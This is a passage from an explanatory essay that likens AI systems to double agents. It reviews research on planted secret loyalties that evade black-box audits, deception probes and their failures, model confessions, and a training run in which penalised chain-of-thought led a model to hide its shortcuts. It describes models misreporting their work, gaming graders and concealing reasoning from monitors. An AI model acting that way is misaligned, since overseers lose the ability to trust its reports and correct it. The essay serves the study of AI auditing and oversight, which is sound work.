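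In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could find a limited form of secret loyalty in language models. They trained three sizes of an openly available model to favour one politician. The models were supposed to encourage users who expressed extreme views that would help this politician if the users acted on them, and to be ordinary, helpful assistants at all other times.

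The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. In everyday conversation, the models hardly differed from the original models.

Lamerton and Roger then used five methods to try to expose the loyalty through conversation alone, such as asking the model about it directly or writing the start of its answer. They varied how much the auditor knew:

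| What the auditor knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that bring out this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it serves | 0% to 17%, depending on the method and the model |

The third row is perhaps the most surprising, because those auditors knew when the model would misbehave and still did not find out whom it served. An automated auditing program also failed to tell the altered models from the originals until it was given the politician's identity. Each figure comes from 30 attempts with one method on one model, so the tests could have missed a success rate of a few per cent. Lamerton and Roger had more success when they used another AI model to inspect samples of the training data. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the total,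 though less precisely than at higher proportions.

Whoever plants such a loyalty acts as the controller, but doesn't need to know which answers people will check if the planted condition seldom comes up in a test. Suppose the condition arises in one conversation in ten thousand, and the model then acts on it 70% of the time. An auditor who checked a thousand conversations at random would have about a 7% chance of seeing the model act on it. In the satellite example, a system with a planted loyalty might judge intentions as well as it could for every country except one.

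This controller also gives up nothing when the AI answers truthfully. The Twenty Committee had to find harmless truths for its agents and argue with the armed services over each release. Someone who plants a loyalty in an AI model relies on accuracy that others have already built into it, so the cost test reveals little. The test could still help if the auditors asked for a truth that would hurt the hidden beneficiary, but they would need some idea of who that was. The auditors who knew the politician's name had this advantage.

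Controlling an AI reporter in this way has one serious weakness. The British read the Abwehr's messages and adjusted their agents' reports in response, but someone who plants a loyalty during training must decide in advance when it will operate and may get no chance to correct it. The models that Lamerton and Roger built failed to act about three in ten times when they were meant to. They were also fairly small, and the experiment was about encouraging extreme acts, so it doesn't show how well anyone could train a large model to slant its factual reports in one country's favour.

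### Whether the comparison with spies misleads

The analysts might reasonably object that most of this has nothing to do with espionage. A system that counts well but judges intentions badly is not deliberately passing them minor truths to win their trust, and neither is one whose training rewarded convincing answers.

The objection is right if the system's only problem is limited ability. The analysts would then be wrong to treat its accurate counts as bait, much as Angleton's staff were when they took the value of Nosenko's information as a measure of the deception to come. Such a system has no reason to save its errors for the most important decision. It should make more mistakes on harder questions, and the analysts can look for them by testing it on old photographs of bases where the commander's intentions are now known. But a controller who expected this test would get the old cases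 right.

The objection is only half right about training. Nobody involved wants the analysts to believe a falsehood, so the first premise of the chickenfeed argument, that a controller wants the other side to believe its source, does not hold. But training still favours whatever earns the graders' approval, and a human simulator earns it whether or not its other answers are true. So a good record still hardly separates the two kinds of source, even without a deceiver. The comparison does get the timing wrong, because a controller waits until a lie will gain him most, while a human simulator errs whenever the evidence would mislead a person. Its errors may still come at the worst moment if a foreign army is trying to mislead the people who study its bases.

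If the system gets an intention wrong, the most likely explanation will usually be limited ability, because difficult questions are common and planted loyalties are presumably rare. But ordinary mistakes can hide deliberate ones. Suppose the analysts learn the truth about ten of the system's judgments on each of 25 countries, and find that it was wrong about one country eight times. If it guesses often and normally gets 47% of such judgments wrong, as in the first row of the table of guessing rates, about one country should look that bad by chance. If it normally gets only 7% wrong, as in the last row, the odds against eight or more chance errors in ten are more than forty million to one. A system that admits when it doesn't know is therefore more useful to the analysts, and a planted loyalty in it is easier to detect.

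## What can be learned about an AI reporter beyond its record

Aleksandr Zhomov could protect himself from the CIA's questions in ways that an AI system cannot. He decided when to meet, put off hard questions and remembered what he had already told the Americans. The analysts who use the satellite system can question it whenever they like and begin again with a copy that has no memory of the last conversation. If they have the model itself, they can also record the calculations that produce each answer. Its developer's training records are far more detailed than anything an intelligence service knows about a volunteer's past.

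Somebody still has to interpret this evidence, however, and people mostly learn to do so from cases in which they already know the truth.

### Asking the same question many times

An analyst could show the system the same photograph of military units in a thousand separate conversations. If it judged the units to be exercising in 550 of them and preparing to attack in 450, she would know that it was unsure, however confident each answer sounded. She could also change one detail at a time, such as the name of the country or a remark that someone would check the answer, to see whether the judgments changed. A spy would soon notice what she was doing, but each copy of the system sees only its own conversation.

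Suppose the system calls the activity an exercise in 60% of 500 photographs when the caption names one country, and in 75% of the same photographs when it names another. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 6 percentage points. A planted loyalty to the second country would explain the difference, but so would that country's annual spring exercises. Changing the caption also would not reveal a loyalty that depended on the terrain or vehicle markings.

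Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, recommend comparisons of this kind to work out why a model misleads people. Their example is a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably learned a habit rather than a way of influencing what the owner thinks.

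They also discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It is unclear whether the model was trying to fool the monitor or had merely acquired a habit. Either way, swapping the nationalities on otherwise identical applications should expose the bias.

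Developers can also change what a model believes, more thoroughly than an intelligence service could ever change what a spy believes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instils contrasting beliefs in a model to measure how far it is pursuing reward. The paper cites a game-playing system that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to run to the right, which looked just like seeking the coin as long as the coin stayed there.

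Repetition reduces accidental errors but not the errors that all the copies share. If the system mistakes a certain kind of winter exercise for preparations to attack, a thousand copies may agree and all be wrong. A standard formula in statistics shows how little their agreement can be worth. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical, the average of *n* answers is as reliable as the average of

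*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand answers are worth about ten. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two. The Abwehr would have had to discount its agents in Britain even more heavily, since one committee approved what they all sent.

Another company's model may offer a less independent opinion than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of 349 models in one collection of test results and 71 in another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average in the first collection and 60% in the second, roughly double the baselines or more. Two models from the same family agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so the two best models would give an analyst less independent opinions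 than she might expect.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model works by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Researchers can record these numbers while it answers and use them to train a probe, a simple classifier that usually multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. They adjust the weights until the totals separate known lies from known honest answers, then apply the probe to new answers. The probe is scored on the same scale as for recognising tests, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to get lies and honest answers the wrong way round.

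Early results looked excellent. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in their training data.

A model's internal activity can also contain information that its answers don't convey. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a very small model had to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe of its internal activity scored at least 0.90 on each of 30 logical structures held out from the probe's training. If the satellite system represented a commander's intentions better than it reported them, the analysts could learn more from a probe than from asking the system.

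Anyone using a probe to judge an AI reporter would first have to know what the probe was detecting. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth, to test whether probes would flag falsehoods that the model would reject when answering as itself. Most existing probes did well when each answer followed the instructions that had produced it. But in that setup every true answer followed ordinary instructions and every false one followed a character's, so a probe could succeed by telling the instructions apart.

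The researchers therefore placed true and false answers after the same character's instructions. In a separate test, they asked for a sum such as 7 + 6 and told the model to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", obeyed it. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, four of the probes scored as follows:

| What the probe learned from | Answers after their own instructions | Answers after the same instructions | Falsehood obeys, truth disobeys |
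|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same request | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, including some where the model had orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probes in the first three rows treated obedience as a sign of honesty because the two had usually occurred together in their training examples. Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe to separate obedience from honesty, and it passed every test they tried. They expect that other misleading associations remain undiscovered. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the tests of obedience and two other suspected confusions, but scored only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same instructions.

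The analysts face their original problem again with a probe. Researchers train a probe on statements they know to be true or false, such as the locations of cities or simple sums, but the analysts want to use it on a judgment of intent that nobody can check. If truth and obedience coincide in every training example, a probe that tracks obedience will fit the examples as well as one that tracks truth. For the same reason, the vault's developers could not tell from correct answers whether they had a direct translator or a human simulator.

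In experiments reported in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on cases in which the model complied scored near zero at its last layer, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases scored 1.000. The probes trained on the mixture even worked on a model that had learned to answer falsely because its training rewarded false answers. The information was available all along, but the researchers needed known examples of deception to find it.

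It is less clear how far a probe can be trusted on harder questions than those it learned from. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalise reasonably well from limited training data. But Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that probes became much less reliable when judging a statement took several steps, such as counting how many cities on a list were in Germany. In some early layers, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" got almost every negated statement wrong. They tested fairly small models, but judging an army's intentions would usually take more steps than counting cities.

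The system may also have no settled view about the commander's intentions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that ordinary probes can only classify statements as true or false, even when the matter is contested or unknown. A probe could therefore make it look as though the model had reached a judgment when it didn't know.

### Finding a lie in six words

The most directly relevant lies may be those about what a model knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In some cases other tests had shown that it did know, and in others it did not. False and true denials could use exactly the same words, "I do not know the answer."

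Someone could score 0.92 for one model across the whole set of replies just by noting which replies denied knowledge, without looking inside the model. Many probes benefited from the same shortcut. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only identically worded replies, most of the probes they had built from honest and deceptive role-play did no better than random measurements.

They then tried a more specific method, taking 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, writing the same denials after all of them, and measuring how the model's internal activity differed between the two sets. This separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. The result is promising, but the method requires questions that people already know the model can or cannot answer.

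Even a useful probe can give a service many false alarms. When Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag only 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, the best result on any model was catching 47% of the lies. Suppose a detector did that well and one answer in a thousand was a lie. In 100,000 answers, it would flag 47 of the 100 lies along with 999 honest answers, so only about one flag in 22 would be correct. If one answer in five was a lie, more than nine flags in ten would be correct. The detector would be quite good at exposing a habitual liar, but it would miss a single decisive lie more than half the time.

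Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet tell how well such detectors would work against a model that deliberately deceives people. Testing them would require examples that researchers could confidently label as strategic deception. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes, so that a supposed lie is an honest mistake.

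A probe can also stop working after the model is trained further. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which average probe scores on unfamiliar kinds of cases fell to 0.38, although the training was not meant to defeat the probe. The developer would have to retest the probe on each new version of the model.

### Searching for a planted aim

Auditors can combine these methods to investigate whether a model has a hidden aim. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders in its training would score highly. Four teams then tried to find out the model's aim, and three succeeded. Those three could study the model's internal activity and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it.

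A single exercise with four teams gives little idea of how often audits would succeed. The teams also had reason to think there was something to find, which auditors of an ordinary model would not. The finding that access matters seems more likely to hold up, since Lamerton and Roger also learned more from samples of the training data than from conversation. A customer who can only send questions to a company's model has about the same access as the team that failed.

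### Paying a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make models report their own misconduct. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the method. After giving its main answer, the model must write a "confession" that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits can reduce the reward for its main answer.

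OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect the reward for the tip and keep what he gained from the offence.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right. It then said in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

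OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, not only those in which it misbehaved, so the share of misconduct it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved half the time, and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

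OpenAI also trained a model with graders that it could fool. The model increasingly exploited the graders' weaknesses in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it was admitting nearly all its failures. According to OpenAI, this happened because an honest account supported by evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one.

That may hold only while the grader can find the evidence. If the satellite system says it has nothing to confess about a judgment of intent, the grader may find this as hard to check as the judgment itself. A human simulator would confess to whatever a person would think it had done wrong. The method is more promising for guesses, since the system could earn a reward for admitting that it had little basis for an answer. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and did not plant secret loyalties in the model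 to see whether it would reveal them.

### When a model's reasoning is penalised

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A supervisor can read it for signs that the model is taking a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. This reasoning is informative as long as the model isn't writing it for the supervisor to read.

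In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, which gave the model a reason to change those notes. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

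If the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 by the end, and the number the model took silently rose from about 11 to 46. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a similar run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that assigned rewards, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the original run, although that run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

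OpenAI and Anthropic have also accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to graders. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well people could monitor the affected models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In an outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agrees and describes one way a serious effect could escape notice.

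For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of these, and the grader marked it down only then, this would happen in about 15 attempts per million. Training is so extensive that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. Its reasoning on other subjects could remain as open as before, so the usual measurements would not change. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed such remarks.

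### What a developer knows

When a stranger offers to spy for an intelligence service, the service has to reconstruct his past from his own account, old records and people who knew him. The developer of an AI model, by contrast, chose most of the examples that shaped the model. The developer can also repeat part of the training with one thing changed, which is impossible with a person's upbringing.

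Google DeepMind used this advantage to find out where Gemini's safety-related behaviour came from. Its researchers took a model that had completed only pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from a very large body of text, and trained it on Gemini's usual example responses. They concluded that these two stages accounted for most of the behaviour, and that later training by reward contributed less than they had expected. They warn that the finding may not apply to other models or to future versions of Gemini.

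Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during training by reward. Such work could, for example, show the satellite analysts that their system had become more confident about intentions without becoming more accurate. The developer could then look for the stage when graders began to reward confidence.

Developers' knowledge has gaps too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of its models' written reasoning to the process that assigned rewards, and did not notice the error before it had affected three models. Developers also train new models partly on the output of older ones, and Redwood Research worries that this could pass on flaws nobody has found, much as an undetected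 double agent might recommend his friends.

Someone who uses another company's model knows far less. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, says that the later stages of training used "vetted instruction tuning data", human preferences and examples of tool use. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on what they disclose, gives Google credit for naming its web crawlers and explaining how sites can opt out. Such disclosures would not help a user discover that someone had added a few thousand documents praising one politician to the training data.

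A user who downloads an openly available model can run probes on it but usually can't inspect its training data. If the developer planted the loyalty, then the developer is the controller, and the controller would be the one giving the account of the model's history. An independent auditor would need the original data and a way to confirm that it was complete.

### Choosing evidence for the fault

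The satellite system's judgments of intent could be unreliable for any of four reasons, and different evidence bears on each:

| Possible fault | Evidence most likely to help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the ability | Repeated questions; admissions of uncertainty | All the copies may make the same confident mistake |
| Its training rewarded convincing answers | Training history; probes trained partly on cases that had fooled people | People discover few such cases |
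| It behaves well only when it recognises a test | Varied settings; internal signs that it has recognised one | It may recognise every variation |
| Someone planted a loyalty | Training data; questions that change who would benefit | The user may lack the data or not know whom to suspect |

Written reasoning could help with all four, provided training has not taught the model to leave things out.

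The analysts should not assume that several favourable results are independent evidence. If the developer trained a probe and a confession grader on the same set of known lies, both could miss the same unfamiliar kind of lie. A search of the training data would be a better check on both tests, since it doesn't depend on recognising a lie in the model's answers.
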